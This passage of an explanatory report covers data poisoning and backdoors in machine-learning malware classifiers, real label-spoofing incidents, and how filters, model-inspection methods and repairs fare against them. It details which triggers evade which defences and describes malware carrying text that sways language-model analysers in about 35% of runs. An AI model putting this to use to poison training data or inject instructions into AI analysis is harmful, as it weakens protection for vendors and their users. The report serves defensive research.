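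They continue training the old model each month instead of starting from scratch, which might increase the risk. This worked better for neural networks because it gives the newest labelled files the most influence, which helps the model keep up with concept drift. But it would also give a few newly chosen poisoned files more influence than they would have in a model trained from scratch. A vendor could occasionally train a second model from scratch and look for files on which the two disagree.

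There is also good evidence that analysts help. In June 2014, a ransomware family called Mecor appeared in Chen and colleagues' Android data, and both their classifier and the best earlier method missed every sample. Mecor accounted for 47% of the malware missed that month. Chen and colleagues' selection rule sent some Mecor files to the analysts, and their classifier's F1 score rose from 0.83 in June to 0.94 in July. The earlier method's rule never picked a Mecor file, and that method's score stayed low for the rest of the year.

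Nobody had poisoned the classifier against Mecor, but the two outcomes show that recovery from an attack would require analysts to see files from the missed family. Both rules select files on which the model is uncertain, but a successful backdoor makes the model confidently wrong. A vendor could reserve some of the analysts' time for files chosen another way, such as at random or because outside engines disagree with the model.

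Classifiers can perform worse when analysts choose files to label at random, and *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) gives figures for estimating the difference. With 50 randomly chosen labels a month, a decision-tree classifier had an F1 score of 62.5% on one Android dataset and 79.2% on another. When analysts labelled the 50 most uncertain files instead, the scores were 81.3% and 88.7%. Choosing all the files at random would therefore hurt performance considerably, but a vendor might accept the loss from choosing a handful that way. None of these tests included an attacker.

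*ADAPT* is a pseudo-labelling method, which saves analysts even more time. But to get a benign label, malware no longer has to fool the antivirus engines, only the model that the vendor is about to retrain. Any malware that the model confidently classifies as benign becomes a mislabelled training example.

The errors can then accumulate. Suppose a poisoned model confidently calls 95 of a family's 100 new files benign each month. Pseudo-labelling adds 95 false labels at the first update and, if nothing corrects them, a total of 570 after six months. The malware author can therefore strengthen the poison just by releasing new versions, whereas the poison in the January example was at risk of dilution.

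As with DroidEvolver, this kind of decay doesn't require an attacker. Alam and colleagues tested several self-training methods on sorting EMBER files into ten malware families and a benign class. A model that received no updates had an F1 score of 62.4%, while one self-training method fell to 11.0%. Their own method reached 65.2%.

*ADAPT* reduces the danger by requiring more confidence for benign labels than for malicious ones. On one Android dataset, the model had to be 96–98% confident to label a file benign, but only 63–70% to label it malicious. Alam and colleagues reason that developers of harmless software have no motive to evade detection. The rule should stop many borderline mistakes, but probably not a backdoor that produces high confidence. The researchers acknowledge that poisoning could make the model reinforce its own errors and keep missing the same malware, and that defending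 against such a targeted attack remains an unsolved problem.

In their tests on the second Android dataset, adding pseudo-labels to 50 well-chosen analyst labels cut the share of missed malware from 15.8% to 9.55%, but raised false alarms from 0.36% to 0.79%. A vendor that wants this benefit could give pseudo-labels an expiry date, keep them separate from outside labels, and replace each one once the antivirus verdicts have settled. An error would then last for weeks instead of staying in the archive permanently.

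No published study appears to have followed an attack on one malware family through many real update cycles. *Jigsaw Puzzle* targeted single families but trained once, on files in random order. Yang, Lie and Papernot kept the files in date order but retrained once and targeted malware in general. The studies with several updates used images, graphs or network traffic, and gave the attacker access that a feed contributor lacks. A better test could use Chen and colleagues' seven years of Android apps, which have dates and family names. A researcher could insert one batch of poison, run the monthly updates under each scheme, and record how many months pass before the classifier catches the family again.

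## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

No public case appears to show a malware family escaping detection because someone poisoned a classifier's training data. But people have sent doctored files to shared repositories, and some of those files changed what antivirus products detected.

An attack of this kind must complete four stages: suspicious files arrive, vendors give them misleading labels, a deployed detector changes, and malware gets past it as a result. Evidence of one stage does not establish that the next one happened, since a vendor may filter the files out or never train on them.

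| Incident | Suspicious submissions | Misleading labels | Change in a deployed detector | Malware missed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky's test files, 2010 | yes, Kaspersky's own experiment | yes | yes, products flagged the test files | none reported |
| Altered harmless files, up to 2013 | yes | yes | yes, products raised false alarms | none reported |
| Ransomware variants, 2020 | yes | debatable | none documented | none reported |

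### The ransomware variants

The last of these, which is the closest to an attack on one family, comes from *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time (the recorded time at which a program was built) and equivalent text strings, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce variants of an existing ransomware file.

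Most of the variants would not run, but several vendors still began to classify them as the ransomware family. The label is defensible because the variants came from the family's code, but it is also misleading because most of them couldn't encrypt anyone's files. A vendor that counted them would overestimate how active the family was.

MITRE also writes that the variants "poisoned the dataset" that machine-learning models use to identify the family, but it reports no measurements of any model. The entry has no references and gives only the year as a date. It doesn't name the family, the vendors or the models, or give the number of samples. Outsiders therefore can't check whether any vendor trained on the files or whether a classifier got worse.

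The motive is also unknown, and MITRE lists the actor as unknown. The submitter may have wanted to corrupt training data, check which variants the engines would miss, or just try out the tool. If the aim was to hide the family, the labels worked against it, because the engines would have had to call the variants benign. In Košťál and Jureček's experiment, altered malware generally made the classifier better at catching similar files when nearly all of it was correctly labeled.

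Broken variants could do more harm to software that sorts malware into families. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), Biggio, Rieck and colleagues attacked one such program, Malheur, which runs each file in a sandbox and groups files that behave alike. They used malware that performed extra actions on top of its original ones.

The attack exploits single-linkage clustering, which measures the distance between two groups by their closest members. Suppose one family sits at 0 on a scale of behaviour and another at 9, and the program merges any groups less than 4 apart. The two families are too far apart to merge. If an attacker adds one file at 3 and another at 6, each gap is only 3, and the program merges everything into one group.

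Poisoned samples making up 3% of the data were enough to ruin Malheur's groupings. The attacker knew the data, the features and the program's settings, and wanted to disrupt the groups in general rather than hide one family. But when a small family disappears into a large group, a vendor can no longer track its detection rate separately. Other systems used the same grouping method to write network signatures automatically, and Biggio and colleagues thought their attack might work on several existing approaches with minor changes.

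### Harmless files that looked malicious

The best-documented incidents outside the laboratory had the opposite effect from hiding malware, because they made antivirus products raise alarms about harmless files.

The first was an open experiment that Kaspersky ran in 2010 to show that competitors were copying its verdicts. It created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them, according to a Kaspersky presentation that Reuters described in 2015. Kaspersky Lab (2015) puts the number of files at 20 and says that it published the experiment and gave the samples to the media.

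A Russian competitor, Dr.Web, ran a similar test without planting a false verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and said they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all the products did. Sharov attributed the spread to many companies following the leaders. If so, an accidental false detection by one engine can spread in the same way as a planted label.

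In 2013 someone poisoned the malware samples that antivirus vendors share, without announcing it. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes what Microsoft saw. Between 6 March and 12 April, about 300 harmless files that someone had altered to look malicious arrived through VirusTotal. Nobody had seen these versions on users' computers, but many vendors passed them on and wrote signatures for them. Microsoft's automated system mistook them for disguised malware, and one of its signatures then flagged genuine harmless code.

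Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that many customers called in March 2013 because the company's antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Batchelder needed about six hours to find the cause. The software closely resembled an altered copy that Microsoft had already classified as malicious.

A second wave began on 29 April and was still going on in October. It consisted of about 2,000 junk files, which nearly caused another false alarm. Batchelder and Jia thought the files were meant to find weaknesses in the signatures. Some vendors passed the files to outside testers, and two crafted files ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. A vendor would then have had a reason to flag useless files to score well. The test data came through some of the same exchanges as the training data, so it could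 contain the same bad files.

Antivirus companies other than Microsoft were also targeted. Avast found a range of altered network drivers, duplicated for different languages. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, described about four waves of bad samples a year for about four years, ending in early 2013. Kaspersky told Reuters that in November 2012 an unknown party had tricked it into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. According to Kaspersky, leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare incidents and agree on a response, but never learned who was responsible.

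### The allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky itself had secretly run a campaign of this kind for more than ten years, and that it peaked between 2009 and 2013. They said its engineers studied rival products, altered important harmless files to look infected and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. Microsoft, AVG and Avast were among the alleged targets. The former employees said the campaign was partly intended to punish companies that copied Kaspersky's detections.

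Kaspersky Lab called the accusation "meritless and simply false" and said that it had never run a secret campaign to cause false alarms. Microsoft and AVG declined to comment, and Avast's operating chief, Ondrej Vlcek, did not respond to a request. Vlcek had previously suspected that well-equipped malware writers were tricking the industry for fun. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Sharov doubted the story, although he was a competitor.

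Reuters later reported on emails from 2009 in which the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, appeared to write about "rubbing out" a rival. The emails did not confirm that anyone had attacked AVG, and Kaspersky Lab said the emails might not be legitimate.

The dispute is over who sent the files. Four companies independently described receiving them, and at Microsoft they led to changes in the product on customers' computers, which is further than the 2020 case is known to have gone. But those changes came from automatically written signatures, and none of the companies mentioned a retrained classifier or malware that escaped detection. In a later experiment, Lan and colleagues used label spoofing to turn the same kind of false alarm into bad training data.

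Microsoft also searched three months of records for signs that someone had gone beyond probing and made its product flag a chosen harmless file as malware. It found six suspicious events, but nothing conclusive. Even a large vendor that knew about the attack and roughly what to look for couldn't tell whether it had succeeded.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Recent reports describe faulty feeds and new kinds of evasion, but no confirmed case of deliberately poisoned training data. In Help Net Security's *Your threat feed is someone else's database* (2026), Ankit Kumar Honey, a manager at the software platform GitHub, describes handling community reports of malicious software packages. Honey's team has to plan for reports that name the wrong package, findings that researchers withdraw and bulk imports that go wrong. A company can also receive its own finding back through a shared feed and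 mistake it for independent confirmation. These errors are unintentional, but an attacker's false report could spread through the same feeds.

*Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026) reports that attackers already exploit some weaknesses in how vendors collect and share data. The weaknesses it names include sandboxes that are easy to recognise and tools that only partly extract the files that malware leaves behind. Both could lead to wrong labels. For example, malware that recognises a sandbox can behave harmlessly inside it, and a vendor that relied on the sandbox might then label the malware benign. But the wrong label would be a side effect of evasion, and nobody has shown that such labels damaged a classifier.

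Malware authors have also begun to target the language models that some vendors use to analyse files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examined 84 samples from four malware families, which the security company Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The samples contained text addressed to an AI system, such as a statement that the program was harmless. The most effective of these techniques swayed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. MITRE describes a separate case from June 2025, in which a malware prototype on VirusTotal contained similar text. It did not work on any of the models that the security company Check Point tried.

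This is evasion, because the text affects the analysis of one file and leaves the model unchanged. It would become poisoning if a vendor later trained a classifier on the language model's verdict, as in pseudo-labelling.

### Why is there no known case?

One explanation is that criminals don't need poisoning because evasion is easier. A malware author can revise a file until no engine flags it and use it that day. A poisoner has to submit many files, wait for a vendor to retrain, and then test the updated product to see whether the attack worked. The attack may fail because the vendor filtered the files, uses different features or took its benign examples from somewhere else.

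An attacker who can evade a detector without poisoning it has little reason to spend months preparing a backdoor. In the tests by Yang, Lie and Papernot, the largest triggers worked almost as well on classifiers that had not been poisoned. An evasion method can also be reused. MITRE records that in 2019 researchers at the company Skylight found a single piece of text that let malicious files past Cylance's AI detector when they added it to the end of a file.

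Malware authors also seem willing to use methods that take little effort and often fail. Fetterman found one message to AI systems copied word for word into nine other scripts, from at least four different actors, over 15 months. Poisoning is harder to copy this way, because a backdoor works only on a model that has learned its trigger.

Many of the malware families in Rahman and colleagues' data did not last from one month to the next. A malware author who expects to abandon a family within weeks gains little from poisoning a classifier that is retrained monthly. Poisoning makes more sense for a group that plans to use related malware for years, or whose evasion tricks keep failing when vendors retrain.

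None of this is a measured comparison of effort, but the events of 2013 are a reason not to assume that poisoning is too much trouble. Someone sent Microsoft and its competitors about 2,300 crafted files over seven months, with no obvious way to make money from them. Planting Tian and colleagues' backdoor in a training set of 100 million files might take only about twice as many. A determined group could send that many, but getting the backdoor to work on an unknown commercial model would be much harder.

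The other explanation is that poisoning has happened and nobody noticed. False alarms get noticed because customers complain when their printers stop working. A customer whose antivirus product misses a malicious file may not find out for months, and then has no way to tell whether the cause was poisoning, evasion or an outdated classifier. The vendor may not be able to tell either, especially if the family is small or the attack used a backdoor.

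Vendors may also keep such findings to themselves. Microsoft presented its findings at an industry conference in 2013, but the companies discussed motives and responses in private, and much of what the public knows about the other targets comes from a news story published two years later. A vendor that found a backdoor in its own classifier would have an even stronger reason to stay quiet, because an announcement could tell criminals which malware the classifier missed.

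The two explanations are compatible. The ease of evasion probably explains most of the lack of public cases involving ordinary criminals, who can already get what they want without touching the training data. This explanation is less convincing for a state or a well-funded group that wants access for years, and such a group would also take the most care to stay hidden. The lack of a public case is therefore decent evidence that poisoning is not a common criminal method, but weak evidence that it has never happened.

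A vendor that has kept old versions of its classifier could check for signs of past poisoning by running them on malware it identified only later and looking for a family that one version caught and the next one missed. It could then start looking for poison in the files added to the training set between those two versions.

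## Can inspecting the data or the model find the poison?

A vendor that suspects poisoning can examine its training files, the trained model or the files that customers later scan. Most detection methods come from image recognition, and each assumes that poison leaves a particular kind of mark. Some of them find crude backdoors in malware classifiers, but *Jigsaw Puzzle* reports that all four methods it tested failed against backdoors that protect a single malware family.

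### Filtering the training files

If an attacker has put the same trigger into thousands of harmless programs, those programs share something that other harmless programs lack. A filter tries to find them without knowing what the trigger is. Severi and colleagues tried three filters on their own attack, with 6,000 poisoned files in EMBER's benign training data of about 300,000 files:

- Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the files' feature vectors vary most and removes the 15% that lie farthest along it. It assumes that the poison stands apart in that direction.
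- HDBSCAN looks for dense groups of similar files, on the assumption that files with the same trigger form a tight cluster.
- Isolation Forest splits the data repeatedly at random values of random features and flags files that end up alone after only a few splits. It assumes that poisoned files have unusual values.

The researchers made the task easier by assuming that an attacker would target the most influential features and running the filters on only 32 of them. The table gives their results for a tree ensemble. The "rare" trigger uses values that few programs have, while the "blended" one uses values that already occur together in harmless software.

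| Filter | Rare trigger: poison removed | Rare trigger: harmless files removed | Blended trigger: poison removed | Blended trigger: harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| HDBSCAN | 64% | 34% | 27% | 38% |
| Isolation Forest | 100% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

Spectral signatures did no better than deleting benign files at random. HDBSCAN found most of the rare-trigger poison but discarded a third of the harmless software. Isolation Forest found all of it while discarding little harmless software, and retraining then raised the detection rate on triggered malware from 59% to 99%. But this result depended on the choice of features, and Isolation Forest found only about 1% of the poison when the researchers ran it on the full feature set.

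No filter worked well on the blended trigger. In 2021 that stealth made the attack much less effective, and the poisoned classifier still caught 83% of malware with the blended trigger before any filtering. Utomo and colleagues found that an attacker can now avoid much of that loss in effectiveness by choosing benign files that resemble malware. On the 2018 EMBER data, their blended trigger had an attack success rate of 87%, and Isolation Forest found none of the poison in three runs. When the trigger used rare values, the filter found every poisoned file. Such a filter is still worth running because it stops careless attackers, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

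### Why harmless software hides poison

Severi and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the variety of harmless software. Poisoned files form a dense group, but so may 50 versions of a popular program, and a filter that removes dense groups may discard both. A filter that removes outliers may discard programs that a company wrote for its own use. A classifier trained on the remaining files may then raise false alarms about the kinds of program that the filter discarded.

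The number of discarded files also becomes unmanageable at commercial scale. If a training set had 50 million benign files, removing 4% of them would discard two million, too many for analysts to check by hand for poisoning.

Wrong labels may also expose poison, since a mislabelled file may sit among files with the opposite label. A filter called Deep KNN finds each training file's nearest neighbours in a model's internal representation and removes the file if its label disagrees with most of theirs. Lan and colleagues tried it on their label spoofing attack against TikTok, which used 100 altered copies of the app labelled malicious. The attack still succeeded in 90–100% of runs on all five classifiers when they were set to allow 1% false alarms. The copies were so similar that each one's neighbours were mostly other copies with the same wrong label.

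Even with the milder of two settings, the filter also cut the MalScan classifier's detection rate on unpoisoned data from 66.8% to 18.5% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detection fell only from 88.6% to 85.1%.

This attack made a harmless app look malicious, but the same weakness would also matter in an attack that hides a malware family. In the earlier straight-boundary example, 20 mislabelled files sat among 10 correctly labelled files from the target family. A vote among neighbours would tend to keep the 20 false labels and remove the 10 true ones. The filter can help only when the attacker's files are a minority in their neighbourhood.

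Other defences also did little against the attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, which makes classifiers misjudge chosen individual files. Without a defence, the classifiers misclassified 92% of the targets on average. Yang and colleagues tried six defences, and the strongest lowered that average only to 82%.

### Looking for a backdoor in the model

Activation clustering takes the values in a neural network's last hidden layer for all training files with one label and uses them to divide the files into two groups. If one group is much smaller than the other, or the two are clearly separate, the method treats that label as poisoned.

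In the *Jigsaw Puzzle* experiments, Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the benign apps and none of the malware. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and usually flags the class if the smaller group holds less than 35% of it. The malware split into groups of 4% and 96% in every model, clean or poisoned, so the method would have flagged files that had not been poisoned. In the test with the Tencentprotect family, the smaller group of benign apps held 32% of them in the clean model and 44% in the poisoned one, so by group size the method would have flagged the clean model and passed the poisoned one.

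The method relies on files with the same true label being hard to separate, but neither malware nor harmless software fits that description well. It is also usually used to find poison whose label the attacker has changed. And splitting the data into two large groups is unlikely to isolate one poisoned app in a thousand.

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would make any file look benign. If the change is unusually small, someone may have taught the model a shortcut. The original method compares the size of this change across many classes, such as kinds of road sign, and looks for an outlier. A malware classifier has only two classes, so Yang and colleagues compared clean and poisoned models instead. The change took 21 added features with the clean models and 20 to 28 with the poisoned ones. Clean malware classifiers evidently have such shortcuts already, which also helps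 explain why some triggers in earlier experiments worked without poisoning.

STRIP checks files as they arrive for scanning. It mixes a file's features with those of many clean files and runs the classifier on each mixture. A strong trigger should push the verdict towards benign whatever the file is mixed with, so unusually consistent verdicts are suspicious.

Yang and colleagues report STRIP's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen file with a trigger a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. STRIP's AUC was 0.801 against a universal backdoor, which hides any malware with the trigger, but only 0.396 to 0.486 against three single-family backdoors, slightly worse than guessing.

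Even STRIP's better result would be of little practical use, because it wrongly flagged 15% of clean files and still missed a third of the files with the universal trigger. When it flagged only 3% of clean files, it missed 97% of the files with the trigger. Yang and colleagues suspect that mixing inputs works better for photographs than for malware features, which are mostly zeros, because the mixed features don't resemble any real program.

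### Training a detector of poisoned models

MNTD gave the best results of the four. The defender trains thousands of small practice models, half clean and half with random backdoors, instead of looking for one particular mark. The defender runs the same test inputs through each model and trains a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones by their outputs. In the stronger version, training also adjusts the test inputs to make the difference easier to detect.

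Yang and colleagues used 4,608 practice models, trained on 2% of the clean data. They first tested MNTD on the stealthiest version of Severi and colleagues' attack, with Windows files and a poisoning rate of 4%. It distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with an AUC of 0.919, which here compares pairs of models rather than pairs of files. So although the blended trigger hid the poisoned files from Isolation Forest, it still changed the model in a way that MNTD could detect.

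On Android, MNTD's AUC was 0.960 for a universal backdoor but only 0.518 to 0.545 for the single-family backdoors. It still did no better than guessing when the researchers built the trigger into real apps and gave MNTD the exact features an attacker could use.

A universal trigger has to outweigh the signs of malice in almost any malicious file, so it changes the model's response to many different inputs. A single-family trigger only has to work alongside that family's own traits. Suppose a defender guessed the trigger for Leadbolt and added it to 1,000 malicious apps chosen at random from the *Jigsaw Puzzle* data. About 14 would belong to Leadbolt, and 13 of those would pass as benign, as would about 86 of the other 986. With a universal trigger, nearly all 1,000 would pass. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, and MNTD's practice models contained no backdoors that depended on a family's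 traits.

Selectivity may not be the whole explanation, since MNTD also missed the much less selective backdoor for Cussul. The universal and single-family tests on Android also differed in more than the type of backdoor. In the universal case, MNTD could use the fact that the trigger came from features typical of benign apps, whereas in the single-family case it had to cover every feature. The single-family attacks also used very little poison, between 0.1% and 0.2%. The experiment shows that MNTD can miss this kind of attack, but not how much each difference contributed.

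Yang and colleagues suggest two approaches, neither of which they tested. The first is to search for a backdoor in one family at a time. This would take 400 searches for their dataset and thousands for EMBER2024, and an attacker could respond by dividing a family into smaller ones with separate triggers. The second is to remove features that distinguish one family from another while keeping general signs of malware. This should make it harder to build a trigger for only one family, but it might also make the classifier worse at recognising unusual families.

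### Removing suspicious clusters

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter for security data that works with both decision trees and neural networks. The filter needs no trusted files, but it assumes that clean-label poison is among the benign files, that it forms small clusters, and that the largest cluster is clean.

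The method sorts the benign files into clusters using a few influential features (16 for EMBER). It trains a model on the malware and the largest benign cluster, then measures the model's loss on every other cluster. It adds the clusters with the lowest loss to the training data and repeats the process. Poisoned files should have high loss, because a model that hasn't learned the trigger should classify these suspicious-looking programs as malware. Once 80% of the clusters have been added, the defender either discards the rest or "patches" them by replacing their most influential features with values from files already accepted as clean.

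The 2024 method keeps the suspicious files out of training while it scores them, so its result doesn't contradict a finding from image recognition. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain (2025)*, a survey, reports that poisoned examples often have unusually low loss early in training. In that case the model is training on the poison and quickly learns the trigger as a shortcut.

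The researchers tested the method on a tenth of EMBER's labelled training data. The table shows attack success rates for rare-value triggers.

| Poisoning rate | No defence | Discarding suspicious clusters | Patching them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 25.1% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 68.2% |

Discarding worked much better than patching, which sometimes left the attack stronger than before. Patching caused fewer false alarms, about 1.6% compared with 2.1% for discarding, a difference of roughly 4,000 to 5,000 alarms per million harmless files. A vendor that removes suspicious software from training is likely to flag more harmless software of the same kind later.

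A second version measures how much the loss on a cluster changes when that cluster is added to the training data. It did well even against the blended trigger. At a poisoning rate of 4%, discarding the clusters it flagged cut the attack success rate from 49% to 1.5%, with 2.4% false alarms. This is much better than Isolation Forest's result and suggests that a trigger can look ordinary but still have an unusual effect on training.

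Severi and colleagues did not test the method on a backdoor for a single family. *Jigsaw Puzzle* puts its trigger into randomly chosen benign apps, so the poisoned files might not cluster as neatly or have such high loss. The method might do better against malware falsely labelled benign, because a model trained on other malware should have high loss on those files. But the method treats every file labelled malicious as clean, so it would not remove harmless files that an attacker had spoofed into the malware class. Severi and colleagues also note that an attacker who knew about the defence could use less influential features in the trigger, though this would probably weaken the attack.

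### Guarantees from divided training data

All these methods can fail against an attack their designers didn't anticipate. Certified defences instead come with a proof that a limited amount of poison cannot change a verdict. One of them, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training files into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and combines the models' verdicts by vote.

Suppose 250 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on a file, with 150 voting malicious and 100 benign. Each poisoned file enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. After 24 changed votes the result would still be 126 to 124, so no set of 24 poisoned files can reverse the verdict. This holds whatever the poisoned files contain, so it would also cover an attack on a single family.

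The guarantee covers fewer poisoned examples than real attacks use. Severi and colleagues report that, with 250 parts, the method could guarantee the verdicts on half of CIFAR-10's photographs against only nine added or removed training examples. Tian and colleagues' backdoor used 30 poisoned files, and *Jigsaw Puzzle* used about 100. More parts would further limit each poisoned file's influence but leave each model less data to learn from.

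That is a particular problem for small families. A family of 37 apps, the average size in the *Jigsaw Puzzle* data, could reach at most 37 of the 250 models. The other 213 would have to recognise it from its resemblance to other malware, so the defence could make the classifier miss a small family even without an attacker. Severi and colleagues rule out certified defences for security products because such defences reduce accuracy too much for vendors that must keep false alarms rare.

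*RPP* (2026) proposes a way to certify the detection of poisoned training samples in backdoor attacks. It also reports that existing defences do much worse on imbalanced data, where they find less of the poison and flag more clean samples. This could matter for Android classifiers, since the *Jigsaw Puzzle* dataset had nine benign apps for every malicious one.

### Repairing a poisoned model

A company that buys a finished classifier can't filter the training data, so it may have to work on the model itself. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) propose a repair for neural networks that requires access to the model's internals and a small set of trusted files, but no knowledge of the trigger.

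Their method uses the average and spread of the values passing through each layer during training, which many networks store. If the training data contained poison, these statistics reflect it. The defender trains a new network on the trusted files while forcing its internal values to match the stored statistics. The connections that change most are the most likely to carry the backdoor. The defender then adds random noise to the original model and retrains it on the trusted files, periodically pushing the suspect connections in the opposite direction from normal training.

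Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a universal Windows backdoor and on *Jigsaw Puzzle*, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5% and trusted files equal to 10% of the training data.

| Backdoor | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, Windows | 99% | 15–18% | 99% | 96–97% |
| Single family, Android | 83–100% | 1–13% | 99% | 97% |

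The paper's abstract describes a reduction to "almost 0%", but only the best Android result was that low. The method also worked on the Android backdoor with far fewer trusted files, about 1% of the training data.

This is the most encouraging result so far against a backdoor for one family, but the test was easier than a real case might be. Nguyen and colleagues chose Kuguo, the largest family, with 2,845 apps or about 19% of the malware, whereas an attacker would more likely want to hide a smaller one. They also used at least five times as much poison as the original *Jigsaw Puzzle* experiment. Smaller amounts of poison may be harder to remove, since two simpler repair methods nearly erased the backdoor at a poisoning rate of 2% but left it at least 70% effective at 0.5%.

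The Windows result partly reflects a defence against evasion. Even a clean classifier missed up to 90% of malware with that trigger, so removing the backdoor alone could not have brought the attack success rate down to 15%. The repair made the classifier more likely to flag files in general as malware, and Nguyen and colleagues say the lost accuracy came from false alarms on harmless files. Half of the Windows test files were harmless, so a loss of about 2.4 points in accuracy would mean false alarms on nearly 5% of them, far too many for most antivirus products. On Android, further training on the trusted files restored accuracy to between 97.5% and 98.2%, while the attack success rate stayed below 9%.

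The trusted files may be hard to get. Nguyen and colleagues suggest public repositories such as AndroZoo and MalwareBazaar, but an attacker may be able to contribute to sources like these, so the defender would have to check the files independently. Severi and colleagues tried another repair method, Selective Amnesia, on a classifier of network traffic. It failed to stop the attack when the trusted data equaled 1% of the training set. Increasing the trusted data to 5% cut the attack success rate from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not stop the attack completely.

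### Repair or retrain?

Nguyen and colleagues favour repair because retraining takes a lot of computing power. Severi and colleagues argue that security models are small and take fairly little computing power to retrain. The second argument is more convincing for a vendor, which already retrains regularly and has the training files. And if the vendor uses decision trees, the repair in *PBP* doesn't apply. A customer who has only the finished model has to repair it, replace it or ask the vendor for a clean version.

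Retraining helps only if the poisoned files have been removed. After Isolation Forest filtered the blended-trigger data, 5,796 of the 6,000 poisoned files remained, and the retrained classifier caught hardly more triggered malware than the old one. A vendor that is unsure could discard more files than the filter flags, such as every file from a suspect source, if its records show where files came from. It would then have to check whether losing harmless examples had caused more false alarms.

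Finding the poison is easier once an analyst has found malware that uses the backdoor. Comparing that malware with older files from the same family may reveal the trigger, and the vendor can search its training data for harmless files with the same feature values. The vendor can then remove those files, add the malware with its correct label and retrain from scratch. Until the new model is ready, a signature can block known copies of the malware.

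## What can records of data origin catch?

A file that looks ordinary on its own may look suspicious beside 300 similar files that the same account sent that week. To make that comparison, a vendor needs provenance records that link each sample to its source, date and label history.

| Field in the record | What the vendor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes | confirm that the stored file is the one that arrived |
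| Source feed, and where that feed got the file | tell original reports from copies |
| Contributor, under a stable pseudonym | count one account's files without knowing who owns it |
| Time first seen | find bursts and enforce a waiting period |
| Each engine's verdict, with the scan date | recalculate a label and see which engine flagged the file first |
| Label changes, with reasons | find files that changed from benign to malicious |
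| Transformations, such as unpacking or feature extraction | repeat the processing and trace errors to a faulty tool |
| Model versions trained on the file | identify which released classifiers learned from it |

Suppose a file arrives on 3 March and none of 68 engines flags it. The vendor labels it benign and trains versions 41 and 42 of its classifier on it. Fourteen engines flag the file by 2 April, and the vendor corrects the label. The correction doesn't change the two trained models, and the vendor needs the last field in the record to know which ones to replace.

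*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends checking before training that records of data origin are complete and consistent.

### Checks on sources

An attacker who needs many files will often make them from a few originals. A similarity hash can link these copies because it gives similar files similar codes, whereas changing one byte of a file changes its whole cryptographic hash. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) used a similarity hash to find near-duplicates while building a dataset of 104,866 Windows programs. A vendor could combine similarity hashes with records of when each file arrived and who contributed it to find bursts like the ransomware variants that reached VirusTotal in 2020.

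In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the number or weight of near-identical files in the training set. Their attack succeeded far more often with 100 altered copies of each malicious file than with five, so a limit of five copies would have weakened it considerably but not stopped it.

Contributors who concentrate on one malware family are harder to find, because the files that hide a family are labeled "benign" and have no family name to count. The vendor has to look for accounts whose files are labeled benign but closely resemble one family's malware. In the earlier straight-boundary example, all 20 of the attacker's files sat among the target family's, which would stand out if one account had sent them. But a software company whose installer resembles malware would stand out too, so this check is better for choosing what analysts examine than for deleting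 files automatically. It would also miss the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack, which puts its trigger into ordinary benign apps.

A label that rests on a single source needs an independent check. Dolejš and colleagues tested one that used three models, each trained on separate data and different features of the files. A file stayed out of the training set if any of the models rejected it. This stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware and let through 84.5% of clean files. On a feed of a million clean files a day, it would hold back 155,000, far too many for analysts to review.

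A waiting period before training, like the 30 days in EMBER2024, also delays new samples that a vendor needs. As a compromise, the vendor could delay only the files labelled benign and train immediately on new malware that engines already recognise. The wait would not protect against clean-label poison.

Vendors can also cap each source's influence. If one account had sent all 10,000 poisoned files in the January example, a limit of 1,000 files per account per month would have kept out 9,000 of them. *Jigsaw Puzzle* needed only about 100 files, which would fit under most limits.

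Deep Partition Aggregation, the defence in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote, could make a cap stronger if the vendor kept all of a contributor's files in the same part instead of dividing files at random. In the earlier example with a vote of 150 to 100, the guarantee would then cover 24 bad accounts, however many files each one sent. The defence would still work less well for small malware families.

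### Signed snapshots

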